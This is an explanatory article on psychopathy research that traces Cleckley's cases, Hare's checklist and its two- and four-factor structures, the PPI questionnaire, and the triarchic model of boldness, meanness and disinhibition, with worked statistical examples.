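# Psychopathy as one trait or several: the two-factor and triarchic models and the successful psychopath

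## What is psychopathy and how is it measured?

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits centred on callousness, manipulativeness and, in most accounts, impulsive rule-breaking. *Misconceptions regarding psychopathic personality* (Berg, Smith and colleagues, 2013) lists its features as callousness, guiltlessness, dishonesty, superficial charm, egocentricity and poor impulse control. Psychopathy has little to do with psychosis. Psychopathic people generally reason soundly, have no delusions and know when they are breaking the law. Many have no history of violence, and some have no criminal record.

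No psychiatric or psychological organisation recognises "psychopathy" as a diagnosis. Heilskov (2026), in *The Great American Disorder*, observes that the concept disappeared from the official manuals almost half a century ago but has persisted in forensic research and popular culture. Courts in most Western countries also hear evidence about psychopathy scores when they judge how dangerous an offender is.

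Psychologists still disagree about whether the scores measure one disposition or several that sometimes coincide. Among the traits in question, charm and steady nerves help a person succeed, impulsiveness mostly hinders success, and callousness could accompany either. The disagreement is partly because the main accounts are based on observations of different groups, first hospital patients, then prisoners, and then university students.

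### Cleckley's patients

"Psychopathic" was long a very broad term. The German psychiatrist Julius Koch introduced it in the late nineteenth century for a range of chronic conditions, and in 1923 Kurt Schneider used it for personality disorders in general (Crego and Widiger, 2014, *Psychopathy and the DSM*). The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley wanted a narrower meaning. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), he described 15 patients in detail and argued that they shared a single, distinct disorder.

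One of them was Max, a boxer and military veteran. The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the “Psychopath”* recounts how Max, once confined, claimed a rare artistic talent, sculpted religious figures out of chewed bread, gave them to the staff and demanded his release in return. In conversation such patients seemed bright, friendly and sane, but their records showed that they could not keep an ordinary life going. Most showed little anxiety, and only a few were chiefly hostile or aggressive. All of them broke the law, by theft, forgery, fraud, drunken disorder or reckless driving, and their crimes seemed somewhat aimless. They took risks that an ordinary criminal would refuse, for very small gains.

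From these cases Cleckley drew 16 criteria. They fall into the three groups that Noba's *Psychopathy*, a textbook module, describes:

| Group | Cleckley's criteria |
|---|---|
| Apparent good adjustment | Superficial charm and good intelligence; no delusions or irrational thinking; no nervousness; suicide rarely carried out |
| Reckless conduct | Unreliability; antisocial acts without adequate motive; poor judgement and failure to learn from experience; wild behaviour with drink and sometimes without; an impersonal, trivial sex life; no life plan |
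| Shallow feeling and deceit | Untruthfulness; no remorse or shame; egocentricity and incapacity for love; poverty of emotion; lack of insight; unresponsiveness in personal relations |

The list is peculiar because doctors do not usually count calmness and charm as evidence of illness. Cleckley included them because he thought every item came from one defect, an inability to feel anything deeply. In his view, a patient who feels little has no reason to be nervous, feels no remorse, and does not learn from disasters because they do not hurt. He compared this emotional deficit to a kind of aphasia in which a person reproduces the sounds of speech without grasping their meaning. He also described a businessman, a scientist, a physician and a psychiatrist who had the same deficit but kept their careers, and he regarded them as incomplete cases. In the 1976 edition of *The mask of sanity*, he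 reported many more patients and a few encouraging attempts at treatment, though these involved too few people to support firm conclusions.

Later researchers have disagreed about how much the charm and calm mattered to Cleckley. In *Cleckley's psychopaths* (2016), Crego and Widiger reported the first systematic ratings of all 15 of his case studies, on his 16 criteria and dozens of other traits. The raters, who were members of the public, gave superficial charm an average of 4.15 on a scale from 1 to 5, the fifth-highest rating among Cleckley's features. Low anxiety and assertiveness also scored high, so the case studies do portray people who seemed calm and confident. But the raters were reading Cleckley's descriptions, so their ratings are better evidence of how he portrayed the patients than of what the patients were like.

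### The Psychopathy Checklist

Other writers of the period worked with offenders and described a nastier character. In a 1964 book, the sociologists William and Joan McCord treated "guiltlessness" and "lovelessness" as the central traits and described people far more aggressive than the charming but irresponsible ones Cleckley had portrayed. The Canadian psychologist Robert Hare also worked in prisons when he began trying to measure psychopathy in the late 1970s. He started from Cleckley's criteria, added items from his own experience and published a 22-item checklist in 1980. In 1991 he published a 20-item revision, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), which became the dominant instrument in the field.

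A trained rater interviews the offender, reads the case files and scores each item based on the person's whole life: 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part or the information is mixed, and 2 if it fits reasonably well. This can take three hours. The items cover both character, such as glib charm, grandiosity, lying, shallow emotion and lack of remorse, and conduct, such as impulsiveness, living off other people, early behaviour problems and a varied criminal record. The maximum score is 40, and the usual North American cut-off for psychopathy is 30, though researchers sometimes use 25. North American prisoners average about 22, and roughly one in five scores 30 or more. Prisoners elsewhere average closer to 17.5.

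A total of 30 can hide a good deal. Take two prisoners who each score 2 on fifteen items and 0 on the other five. They have the same total and may have only ten items in common. (The items also sort into two halves, Factor 1 for the interpersonal and emotional traits and Factor 2 for the impulsive, antisocial way of life.)

Understanding how Hare chose the items requires knowing what a correlation is. A correlation, written *r*, is a number between −1 and +1 that describes how closely two measurements move together across a group of people. At +1, a rise in one always goes with a proportional rise in the other. At 0, a straight-line rule can't help predict one from the other, and below 0, one tends to fall as the other rises. Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measurement that goes with variation in the other, so a correlation of 0.5, which psychologists consider respectable,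 accounts for a quarter of the variation.

Hare dropped the candidate items that correlated weakly with the total score, including Cleckley's signs of good adjustment. This is standard practice, and it is sensible if the test is supposed to measure one thing. But if psychopathy is a blend of two unrelated traits, the same procedure will remove most of the items for whichever trait has fewer. Researchers cannot tell from the procedure which case applies. Because the signs of good adjustment were dropped, prisoners who score high on the PCL-R look more like the McCords' cold aggressors than like Max, as Noba also concludes.

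### Questionnaires for everyone else

A three-hour interview backed by a criminal file is unsuitable for studying students or office workers. Scott Lilienfeld and Brian Andrews designed the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) for people outside prison, developed it with undergraduates and published it in 1996. Respondents rate statements about themselves on a four-point scale from false to true. The original had 187 items and the 2005 revision, the PPI-R, has 154, none of which is directly about crime.

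The items form eight scales. Social potency (the ability to charm and influence people), stress immunity and fearlessness combine into a broader score called fearless dominance. Four more scales, covering ruthless egocentricity, lack of planning, nonconformity and a habit of blaming others, combine into self-centred impulsivity. Coldheartedness belongs to neither. Lilienfeld and Andrews drew on Cleckley and similar accounts of personality, so their scales include the calm and charm that Hare had largely discarded. In typical samples, fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity do not correlate, whereas the two halves of the PCL-R correlate at about 0.5.

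Other questionnaires include the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure (TriPM), which has separate scales for boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Social psychologists also use short "Dark Triad" scales, which measure psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (cynical, calculating manipulation) as ordinary personality traits. All of these depend on people describing themselves honestly, which is a problem because dishonesty is one of the traits being measured.

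The choice of sample affects what an instrument picks up. Callous people with enough self-control to stay out of trouble rarely end up in prison, so a researcher who studies only prisoners will tend to find callousness together with impulsive crime. Boduszek, Debowska and colleagues (2018), in *Psychopathic Personality Traits Scale (PPTS)*, argue that this happened to the field as a whole, because early observers worked in prisons and clinics, met too many violent people and made violence part of the definition. Community samples, by contrast, contain few severe cases, and a high scorer on a student questionnaire may simply be a confident extravert who likes risk. When researchers gave the PPI to female students and female prisoners, the two groups had the same average total, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the total measures psychopathy, since psychopathy is supposed to be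 common in prisons.

PPI and PCL-R scores should therefore not be treated as measurements of the same thing. They correlate moderately at best, partly because the PPI relies on self-report while a rater scores the PCL-R using a file, and partly because the designers of the two tests had different ideas of what a psychopathic person is like.

### Antisocial personality disorder

The manuals instead list antisocial personality disorder. The first two editions of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) followed Cleckley, but their wording was vague and left much to each clinician's judgement. The third edition, published in 1980, based the diagnosis on conduct that anyone could check: truancy, fighting, lying and stealing in childhood, continuing as law-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility in adulthood. Psychiatrists can agree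 much more easily on whether a boy skipped school than on whether his feelings are shallow.

The drawback was that the diagnosis came to describe a different group of people. Berg and colleagues describe psychopathy as largely a matter of personality and antisocial personality disorder as largely a matter of behaviour. A man with a long record of bar fights and burglaries that began at twelve, who is anxious, quick to anger and ashamed afterwards, may well qualify for the diagnosis without being especially psychopathic. A smooth swindler with an unremarkable childhood may be very psychopathic and not qualify. Most people who meet the diagnostic criteria lack the personality features that Cleckley emphasised. Crego and Widiger say the relation between the diagnosis and the various models of psychopathy has been problematic since then. The fifth edition, in 2013, kept the behavioural criteria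 and added an alternative scheme based on personality traits in a separate section.

The PCL-R falls between the two because it scores both character and criminal history. Boduszek and colleagues would remove criminal history because they see crime as a possible consequence of psychopathy, not part of it. They have a point, at least for research. If past crimes raise a person's psychopathy score, then the finding that psychopaths commit many crimes is partly circular.

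### A matter of degree

Most researchers now think that psychopathy varies by degree, as height does. Cleckley thought that psychopaths were a distinct kind of person, as haemophiliacs are, and the use of a cut-off of 30 suggests the same. Researchers have a way of testing whether the difference is one of degree or of kind.

Statisticians can test whether there are two kinds of people, psychopathic and not, or only a continuum by looking at how signs of psychopathy correlate. The test relies on the fact that mixing two groups can create a correlation. Height and depth of voice, for example, correlate strongly in a mixed crowd because men are on average taller than women and have deeper voices, but they hardly correlate among men alone or women alone. To run the test, statisticians order people by one sign of psychopathy, divide them into slices, and measure how strongly two other signs correlate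 within each slice. The correlation should peak in the slice where the two kinds are most evenly mixed, or show no such peak if there is only a continuum.

An early analysis of this general type pointed to a separate class, but only on items about childhood problem behaviour. Later researchers tested prisoners' PPI scores, then PCL-R ratings from a larger prison sample, and found no separate class in either. Reviewers have found serious flaws in the few studies that reported one. Some laboratory measure of emotion or attention might still reveal a natural boundary. For now the cut-off is a convention, and "psychopath" is shorthand for someone high on the relevant traits. A prisoner who scores 31 differs only slightly from one who scores 29.

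### Factor analysis and incremental validity

Researchers debating whether psychopathy is one trait or several rely heavily on factor analysis, which identifies test items whose scores rise and fall together. One such test, a questionnaire by Boduszek and colleagues, asks people to agree or disagree with 20 statements. Two of them are "I don't care if I upset someone to get what I want" and "What other people feel doesn't concern me". Two others are about knowing how to make someone feel guilty and how to use compliments to get something.

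Suppose the first two items correlate at 0.5, as do the other two, but any item from one pair correlates at only 0.1 with any item from the other. Someone who agrees with one uncaring statement will then often agree with the second, but their answer only weakly predicts whether they are good at flattery. The simplest explanation is two underlying traits, unconcern and skill at manipulation, each of which influences one pair of answers. Factor analysts call such inferred traits factors. If all four items had correlated with each other at 0.5, one factor would have been enough.

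A loading measures how strongly an item reflects its factor. Among 743 prisoners in Pennsylvania, the two uncaring statements had loadings of 0.57 and 0.70 on the factor for unconcern. Multiplying the loadings gives 0.40, which is the part of the correlation between the two answers that this factor accounts for.

The team then compared whole models on a fit index where 0.90 counts as acceptable. A single factor for all 20 items reached 0.69, and four factors reached 0.80. The fit rose to 0.95 only after the researchers also allowed for whether items were phrased as skills ("I know how to...") or as attitudes. One trait clearly was not enough, but a good part of the pattern came from wording, which is a reason for caution about any count of the traits in psychopathy that rests on one questionnaire. The factors also depend on which questions are included, so a questionnaire with no questions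 about nerves cannot produce a factor for calmness.

The later arguments also depend on the idea of incremental validity. A trait has incremental validity if it helps to predict something once the other traits are already known. Suppose impulsiveness correlates at 0.4 with number of arrests, callousness correlates at 0.2 with arrests, and the two traits correlate at 0.5 with each other. Callous people then have more arrests than average, but callousness adds nothing to a prediction based on impulsiveness, because its correlation with arrests is exactly what its overlap with impulsiveness would produce (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). If callousness correlated at 0.35 with arrests instead, adding it would raise the share of variation explained from 16 to 19 per cent.

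### Two kinds of empathy

Nearly every description of psychopathy mentions a "lack of empathy," a phrase that conflates two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. A torturer could use cognitive empathy, but affective empathy would hamper the torture.

Cleckley seems to have thought his patients could neither understand others' emotions nor be moved by them. He likened them to people born completely colour-blind, who can repeat the words for colours but have no idea what they are missing. That fits badly with the skilled manipulator, who has to read people well to manipulate them. Boduszek and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two pictures. They expect highly psychopathic people of superior intelligence to understand others' emotions well, and less intelligent ones to understand them poorly. They expect intelligence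 to make no difference to whether either group is moved by those emotions.

Questionnaires do not clearly distinguish the cognitive kind from the affective kind. In the Pennsylvania data, merging the cognitive and affective items into one factor, with the same allowance for phrasing, lowered the fit only from 0.95 to 0.93. This may be partly because of the items themselves. One cognitive item is about *trying* to imagine how criticism would make somebody feel, and a person might disagree with it either because they cannot imagine the feeling or because they can but do not bother.

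## Why did researchers divide psychopathy into two factors?

Robert Hare designed the Psychopathy Checklist to measure a single disorder. In *Factor structure of the Psychopathy Checklist* (1988), Harpur, Hakstian and Hare ran a factor analysis on it and found two clusters of items. Prisoners with high ratings for lying also tended to have high ratings for lack of remorse, and impulsive prisoners tended to have been in trouble as boys. Items correlated more strongly within each cluster than between the two.

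These clusters are Factor 1, the interpersonal and emotional traits, and Factor 2, the impulsive, antisocial way of life. Later researchers divided each factor again, and the table shows both divisions.

| Factor | Later subdivision | PCL-R items |
|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | Glib charm; grandiose self-worth; pathological lying; conning and manipulation |
| Factor 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse; shallow emotion; callousness; failure to accept responsibility |
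| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | Need for stimulation; impulsiveness; irresponsibility; living off others; no realistic long-term goals |
| Factor 2 | Antisocial | Poor control of behaviour; early behaviour problems; juvenile delinquency; revoked parole or other conditional release; varied criminal record (added to the factor in 2003) |
| Neither | None | Promiscuity; many short marriages |

The correlation between the two factors is 0.5 to 0.6 in most studies, so a person can score high on one and low on the other. If scores follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.5, a third of the people in the top half for Factor 1 are in the bottom half for Factor 2.

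The two factors are associated with different traits and outcomes, which is a better reason to separate them than their imperfect correlation with each other. Arithmetic and vocabulary scores also correlate imperfectly, yet psychologists combine them into an IQ score. Harpur, Hakstian and Hare reported the different associations in a 1989 follow-up, which Lynam, Hoyle and Newman (2006) summarise in *The Perils of Partialling*. Factor 1 was more closely associated with dominance, low anxiety and clinicians' overall impression of how psychopathic someone was. Factor 2 was more closely associated with antisocial personality disorder, low social class, poor schooling, bad behaviour in prison and reoffending.

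Alcohol and drug problems are also associated mainly with Factor 2, as is violence, particularly angry violence in response to provocation. Factor 2 also accounts for most of the checklist's ability to predict future violence. In a pooled sample of 1,711 patients, offenders and young people in the justice system, suicidal behaviour correlated at 0.13 with Factor 2 and at 0.01 with Factor 1, after adjustment for the overlap between the two factors.

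Factor 2 includes juvenile delinquency and revoked parole, so we would expect it to predict further offences. Its link with social class is also ambiguous, since police may arrest a poor boy for something that a richer one gets away with.

Laboratory results are harder to dismiss on those grounds. Researchers played pleasant and unpleasant sounds to prisoners and recorded skin conductance, which rises as people sweat. Prisoners high on Factor 1 reacted weakly to both kinds of sound, whatever their Factor 2 score. Prisoners high only on Factor 2 instead showed a delay before their heart rates responded differently to emotional and neutral sounds.

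### Suppressor effects

Findings on anxiety gave researchers especially good reason to doubt a single score. Cleckley's patients were strikingly calm, yet PCL-R totals barely correlate with anxiety. The usual explanation is that Factor 1 is associated with less anxiety and Factor 2 with more, so the two associations cancel out in the total.

The same cancelling can distort a single factor's correlation with anxiety. Suppose that in one prison the two factors correlate at 0.5, and anxiety correlates at 0.25 with Factor 2 and at zero with Factor 1. The callous, manipulative prisoners who score high on Factor 1 would seem exactly as anxious as everyone else. But they also tend to score high on Factor 2, which goes with anxiety, so something must be offsetting the extra anxiety.

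To find out how much, statisticians predict anxiety from both factors at once. Each factor gets a standardised weight: the predicted change in anxiety when that factor rises by one standard deviation (the usual unit of spread) and the other factor stays the same. For Factor 1 the formula is

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of anxiety with Factor 1 and Factor 2, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the factors. Swapping r₁ and r₂ gives the weight for Factor 2. In the invented prison:

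β₁ = (0 − 0.25 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.25) = −0.17

β₂ = (0.25 − 0 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.25) = +0.33

So if two prisoners have the same Factor 2 score and one scores a standard deviation higher on Factor 1, that prisoner should be about 0.17 standard deviations less anxious. The raw correlation doesn't show this difference because a prisoner one standard deviation above average on Factor 1 is typically half a standard deviation above average on Factor 2. His Factor 1 score lowers his predicted anxiety by 0.17 standard deviations, and his Factor 2 score raises it by about the same amount (half of 0.33).

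Psychologists call this a suppressor effect. In the example, Factor 1 has zero correlation with anxiety, but adding it to Factor 2 raises the share of variation in anxiety explained from 6.3 to 8.3 per cent.

Hicks and Patrick reported suppressor effects in offenders in 2006. According to *Relations of Distinct Psychopathic Personality Traits with Anxiety and Fear*, accounting for these effects gives convincing evidence that Factor 1 is associated with less distress, fear and anger, and Factor 2 with more negative emotion. A study of 143 children referred to a clinic found a similar pattern. Children with conduct problems tended to be more anxious, while those who were callous and unemotional tended to be less anxious, and the gap widened when the researchers controlled for the overlap between the two.

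Lynam and colleagues distrust this kind of adjustment because it is hard to know what remains of Factor 1 after subtracting everything it shares with Factor 2. If the two factors correlate at 0.5, the subtraction removes a quarter of the variation in Factor 1. Most of the variation removed is signal, while the random error remains, so a reliability of 0.80 (meaning that a fifth of the variation is error) drops to 0.73. When they tried the procedure on data from 696 prisoners, the adjusted scores bore little resemblance to the originals.

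Sometimes the remainder is easy to interpret. In a 1941 example, a test of mechanical ability predicted pilots' performance better once researchers controlled for verbal ability, because candidates needed verbal skill to read the instructions. Removing that skill from the scores left something closer to mechanical ability. But subtracting an antisocial way of life from callousness and charm might leave either a purer callousness or mostly charm. Hoyle, Lynam and colleagues (2023) have since renewed the objection in *The questionable practice of partialing*.

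This objection does not undermine the two-factor division, because the 1989 comparison relied mainly on raw correlations. It does weaken the claim that Factor 1 is associated with calmness when that association appears only after the adjustment.

### Three factors or four

The early evidence for two factors relied heavily on congruence coefficients, which compare the patterns of factor loadings in two samples. In *Understanding the structure of the Psychopathy Checklist*, Cooke, Michie and Skeem (2007) call this an inadequate test. Cooke and Michie had used stricter methods in 2001, concluded that the two-factor model was untenable, and proposed three factors.

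Cooke and Michie used item response theory, among other methods, to check how sharply each item separates people with more of a trait from people with less. The items about antisocial behaviour mostly did this badly. An offender could also get the maximum score on some of them without any sign that the behaviour was persistent or showed up in different parts of his life, as a trait would. Cooke and Michie dropped seven items: the whole antisocial row of the table, plus promiscuity and short marriages. The remaining 13 formed the interpersonal, affective and lifestyle groups, under an overall psychopathy factor. Other researchers have found the same structure in new samples and with other instruments.

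Hare put the antisocial items back as a fourth group in 2003, and he and Craig Neumann have defended the four "facets" since then. In *The super-ordinate nature of the psychopathy checklist-revised* (2007), Neumann, Hare and Newman reason that the facets correlate because they are all signs of one higher-order factor, which may unify the disorder.

So both camps believe in one overall trait. Correlations between the groups are not enough to establish it, though, and Cooke and colleagues explain why. Four groups have six correlations between them. An overall factor has to reproduce all six from just four loadings, one per group. This works only if the correlations line up in a particular way:

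r₁₂ × r₃₄ = r₁₃ × r₂₄ = r₁₄ × r₂₃

If they don't line up, the four groups may simply tend to occur in the same people for various reasons. Addiction, for example, often accompanies psychopathy. Adding a fifth group of items about addiction would produce more positive correlations, but few experts would call addiction a core feature of psychopathy.

This is a fair challenge to the four-facet model, but the same arithmetic is also a problem for Cooke and Michie. Three groups have only three correlations between them, and an overall factor with three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. For example, loadings of about 0.87, 0.69 and 0.58 produce correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Cooke and Michie's model therefore fits exactly as well as one with three correlated traits and no overall factor, so its good fit is not evidence that a single disorder underlies the three.

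Cooke and colleagues count at least ten versions of "the four-factor model". In some, researchers add up the items in each group before the analysis starts, so they assume the four groups and test only a one-factor model.

Roy, Mezhenska and colleagues (2025) provide more recent support for the facets in *Validating a Four-Factor Model of Psychopathic Personality from the Triarchic Psychopathy Measure*. They took 23 items from a questionnaire that other researchers had designed to measure three traits and grouped them into the four facets. The model scored 0.94 on a fit index where 0.90 is acceptable, both with 1,064 members of the public and with 159 British prisoners, so the four facets are evidently not just a product of prison files. But the senior author had picked the items because their content matched the facets, so the result shows that a four-facet scale can be built this way, not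 that the four facets are the natural way to divide psychopathy.

The facets differ in what they predict. *Emotional Processing in Incarcerated Men and Women* found that prisoners who scored higher on the interpersonal, affective and lifestyle facets had more difficulty processing emotions, whereas the antisocial facet was unrelated to overall difficulty. Only the affective facet was associated with impoverished emotional expression.

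### Is crime a part of psychopathy or a result of it?

In Britain this question had legal consequences. The government's Dangerous and Severe Personality Disorder programme relied on the PCL-R to select people. To detain someone under the European Convention on Human Rights, officials had to show a link between the person's disorder and future crime. Cooke and colleagues object that this reasoning is circular if the person's criminal record was part of the evidence for the disorder.

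In a 2010 exchange with Hare and Neumann, Skeem and Cooke argued that researchers have confused the checklist with what it is supposed to measure. In their view, psychopathy is a matter of personality, and crime is one of its possible consequences.

Hare and Neumann have defended the antisocial items partly by arguing that they improve predictions of violence. They do, but Cooke and colleagues reply that a person's age, sex or history of drug use would also improve the predictions, even though being male, for example, is not a symptom of psychopathy.

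A more interesting defence of using a single score is that character and conduct shape each other as a person grows up. A boy who starts mugging people at thirteen may become more callous as he gets used to his victims' distress. This is plausible, and it undermines any simple story in which fixed traits come first and crimes follow. But it is an odd reason to combine the two in one score, because researchers need to measure crime and callousness separately to find out whether crime makes people callous.

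Hare and Neumann also distinguish antisocial conduct from crime. A person can lie, exploit friends and ruin colleagues without breaking any law. Roy and colleagues, who include Neumann, therefore describe the antisocial facet as low tolerance of frustration and a long-standing disregard for social norms, "not necessarily criminal". This is more attractive as a theory than one that requires convictions, but it does not describe the PCL-R very well, because three of the five antisocial items are juvenile delinquency, revoked release and a varied criminal record.

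The 2010 exchange narrowed the disagreement. Both sides accept that psychopathic traits are associated with antisocial behaviour and that some psychopathic people do harm without committing crimes. They may also agree that crime is not essential to psychopathy. They still disagree about whether antisocial behaviour in the broad sense should be part of the definition.

The five antisocial items are worth 10 of the 40 points, so someone who scores zero on all five can reach the usual cut-off of 30 only with full marks on the other 15 items, including impulsiveness, irresponsibility and many short marriages. A cold, deceitful person with a steady job and a clean record will almost never count as a psychopath by that cut-off. This follows from the scoring, so it can't be evidence about whether such people exist.

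A scale without crime items allows a fairer test. Boduszek and colleagues used their own such scale to group prisoners by their pattern of traits. Violent offenders were the most likely to belong to a small group, 7 per cent of the sample, with high psychopathy overall. Property and white-collar offenders were the most likely to belong to a group three times as large that stood out for manipulation. Different psychopathic traits may therefore lead to different crimes, though everyone in the sample had committed a crime.

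### The PPI's two factors

The PCL-R's two factors correlate with each other, but those of the PPI, the questionnaire for people outside prison, hardly do. In *Factor Structure of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory*, Benning, Patrick and colleagues (2003) derived the PPI's factors, fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity, from the answers of 353 male twins in the community.

Benning and colleagues saw a parallel between the two PPI factors and those of the PCL-R. People high on fearless dominance were dominant, calm and adventurous, much as Factor 1 would suggest, while self-centred impulsivity went with negative emotion and weak restraint. The parallel is seriously incomplete, because callousness is an important part of Factor 1 and neither PPI factor includes coldheartedness, the PPI scale closest to it.

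The near-zero correlation is a problem for the view that psychopathy is a syndrome, meaning a set of features that occur together more often than chance would predict. If a tenth of people score high on each factor and the factors are unrelated, one person in a hundred will score high on both by chance. If the scores follow a bell curve and have the PCL-R's correlation of 0.5, about three in a hundred will. A total score also becomes hard to interpret, because a calm, charming person who plans ahead can get the same total as a nervous, reckless one who blames everyone else, even if no common trait underlies both scores.

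One answer is that psychopathy is a combination of separate traits. Fearlessness might do little harm in a prudent person and a lot in a reckless one, even if fearlessness and recklessness don't make each other more likely. This view is coherent, but it means that no single underlying condition produces all the features. Another answer is to exclude fearless dominance from psychopathy, and psychologists still argue over whether it belongs.

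Neumann, Malterer and Newman (2008), in *Factor Structure of the Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI)*, tested the two-factor model on 1,224 men in Wisconsin prisons and found that it fit the data very poorly. It scored 0.49 on a fit index where 0.90 is acceptable, and 0.26 on a measure of error that should stay below about 0.08.

The correlations between the scales show what went wrong. Fearlessness should go with stress immunity, since both belong to fearless dominance, but among these prisoners the correlation was zero. Fearlessness correlated at 0.56 with nonconformity and at 0.39 with egocentricity, both of which belong to the other factor. When the researchers let the data suggest a structure, they got three factors:

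- fearlessness, nonconformity, blaming others and egocentricity
- stress immunity and social potency
- coldheartedness and lack of planning

Among prisoners, willingness to take risks and calmness under stress no longer loaded on the same factor, and coldheartedness, previously on its own, now shared a factor with another trait. Neumann and colleagues noted that fearlessness had also loaded on both factors in earlier student and community samples, so they doubt that the result is specific to prisoners.

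Their own alternative is not very secure either. It only just reached 0.90, and only after they fixed the loadings at values taken from the same prisoners' data, which made the test easier to pass. The two-factor model they rejected also produced an impossible negative error for one scale, so the reported correlation of 0.26 between fearless dominance and self-centred impulsivity may not mean much. The safest reading is that calm and charm belong together and that fearlessness belongs partly with recklessness. The PPI's two halves are probably less separate than their near-zero correlation suggests.

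### Primary and secondary psychopathy

Clinicians suspected that the label "psychopath" covered two kinds of people long before anyone did factor analyses of checklists. In the 1940s the psychiatrist Benjamin Karpman separated primary psychopaths, who seemed to lack a conscience by nature, from secondary ones, whose similar behaviour grew out of emotional disturbance. Primary psychopaths are calm and unfeeling, while secondary psychopaths are anxious, moody and easily provoked, and often have a history of abuse. Secondary psychopaths can still be just as indifferent to their victims.

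Factors 1 and 2 are dimensions on which everyone has a score, while Karpman's primary and secondary psychopaths are groups of people. Primary psychopathy is therefore not the same as Factor 1, nor secondary psychopathy the same as Factor 2. A secondary psychopath, for example, can score high on both factors.

Some evidence for the groups comes from a study of 96 male prisoners who all counted as psychopathic on the PCL-R. When researchers sorted the men by general personality, the best solution had two clusters. Men in one cluster reacted little to stress and were assertive and driven, while those in the other had strong negative emotions, little restraint and little closeness to other people. The sample was small, and methods of this kind can produce clusters even when people vary along a continuum, so the study doesn't establish that there are exactly two types.

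Still, both calm and anxious men can clearly score above the checklist's cut-off. Hare left out Cleckley's signs of good adjustment, so a man doesn't have to be calm to score as a psychopath. Anxious, volatile men are also common in prisons. In a comparison covering 1,281 offenders, PCL-R totals matched Karpman's description of the secondary psychopath better than they matched other classic descriptions. A researcher who averages the anxiety scores of everyone above the cut-off may well be combining calm men with distressed ones, and the resulting middle score would describe neither group.

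## What are boldness, meanness and disinhibition?

In 2009 the psychologists Christopher Patrick, Don Fowles and Robert Krueger suggested that their colleagues had been describing different mixtures of the same three traits: boldness, meanness and disinhibition. Their account is called the triarchic model.

Bold people are socially assertive, stay calm under stress, recover quickly from setbacks and like risk. Mean people lack empathy and close attachments, hold others in contempt and exploit them, and may feel powerful when they are cruel. Disinhibited people act on impulse, plan badly, struggle to control their emotions and are often hostile and mistrustful.

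All three traits draw on earlier work on psychopathy. Boldness is based mainly on the calm and charm of Cleckley's patients, and partly on the PPI's fearless dominance and the psychologist David Lykken's view that psychopathy grew out of unusually weak fear. Meanness resembles the "guiltlessness" and "lovelessness" that the McCords emphasised, and it draws on research into callous-unemotional traits, the term for callousness, lack of guilt and shallow emotion in children and adolescents. Disinhibition appears in nearly every account of psychopathy. Patrick (2010), in *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy*, argues that Cleckley and his contemporaries agreed about disinhibition, but that Cleckley paired it mostly with boldness while writers who worked with criminals paired it mostly with meanness.

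### The older tests as mixtures

Patrick and colleagues describe the existing tests in terms of these three traits. The table shows roughly how much of each trait they see in each test.

| Measure | Boldness | Meanness | Disinhibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R Factor 1 | Some | Mostly | Little |
| PCL-R Factor 2 | Little | Some | Mostly |
| PPI fearless dominance | Mostly | Little | Little |
| PPI self-centred impulsivity | Little | Some | Mostly |
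| PPI coldheartedness | Little | Mostly | Little |
| Antisocial personality disorder | Almost none | Some | Mostly |

Meanness would explain why the two factors of the PCL-R correlate and those of the PPI hardly do. Patrick attributes most of the PCL-R correlation to meanness, which raises scores on both factors. In the PPI, meanness raises scores on self-centred impulsivity but has little effect on fearless dominance.

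The triarchic model also suggests what remains of Factor 1 after researchers statistically remove its overlap with Factor 2. If the overlap is mostly meanness, the remainder should contain a larger share of boldness. The low anxiety that appears after this adjustment would then reflect boldness, and would be little evidence of whether callous people are calm.

Hare and his critics disagreed about the number of facets, but both sides put a single overall trait above them. Patrick, Fowles and Krueger instead treat the three traits as separate components that combine differently in different people, not as signs of one underlying psychopathy. Boldness and disinhibition therefore don't have to correlate. Their near-zero correlation is a problem for the view that psychopathy is a syndrome, but it is consistent with this model. However, three traits that can be combined in different proportions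 can describe many tests after the fact, so the table is not strong evidence that these are the right three.

If there is no overall trait, it is less obvious who counts as a psychopath. In his Noba textbook module, Patrick counts highly disinhibited people as psychopaths if they are also high in boldness or meanness. Being high in only one of the three is not enough, so neither a fearless mountaineer nor an impulsive but warm-hearted drug user would count. Different combinations would also produce different kinds of psychopath, such as Karpman's calm and anxious types. But the rule does not clearly cover bold, mean people with good self-control, who matter most for the question of whether callousness can coexist with competent, orderly behaviour.

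### The Triarchic Psychopathy Measure

Patrick's group wrote the TriPM, and PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* lists all 58 of its statements. Respondents mark each statement true (3 points), somewhat true (2), somewhat false (1) or false (0), and 17 statements are scored in reverse. The boldness and meanness scales each have 19 statements and a maximum score of 57, and the disinhibition scale has 20 statements and a maximum score of 60.

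People score high on boldness if they agree that they naturally take charge, cope well with stress and can persuade others, and deny that unfamiliar situations worry them. The meanness statements cover being untroubled by other people's pain, provoking people for fun and not caring who gets hurt. The disinhibition statements cover acting before thinking, missing appointments, getting bored quickly and losing friends through irresponsibility.

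Two meanness statements are about enjoying danger, although a taste for risk belongs to boldness, so the two scales overlap slightly. Five of the disinhibition statements are about stealing, robbery or fraud, so a researcher who uses that scale to predict crime is partly using past crime to predict it, the same circularity as with the PCL-R.

Patrick's group took the meanness and disinhibition statements from a 415-item inventory of impulsive, aggressive and addictive behaviour, and the boldness statements from a new inventory that extended fearless dominance. Among 156 male prisoners, the boldness scale correlated at 0.77 with fearless dominance, so the two are nearly interchangeable. Meanness correlates at about 0.4 with disinhibition and 0.2 with boldness, while boldness and disinhibition hardly correlate.

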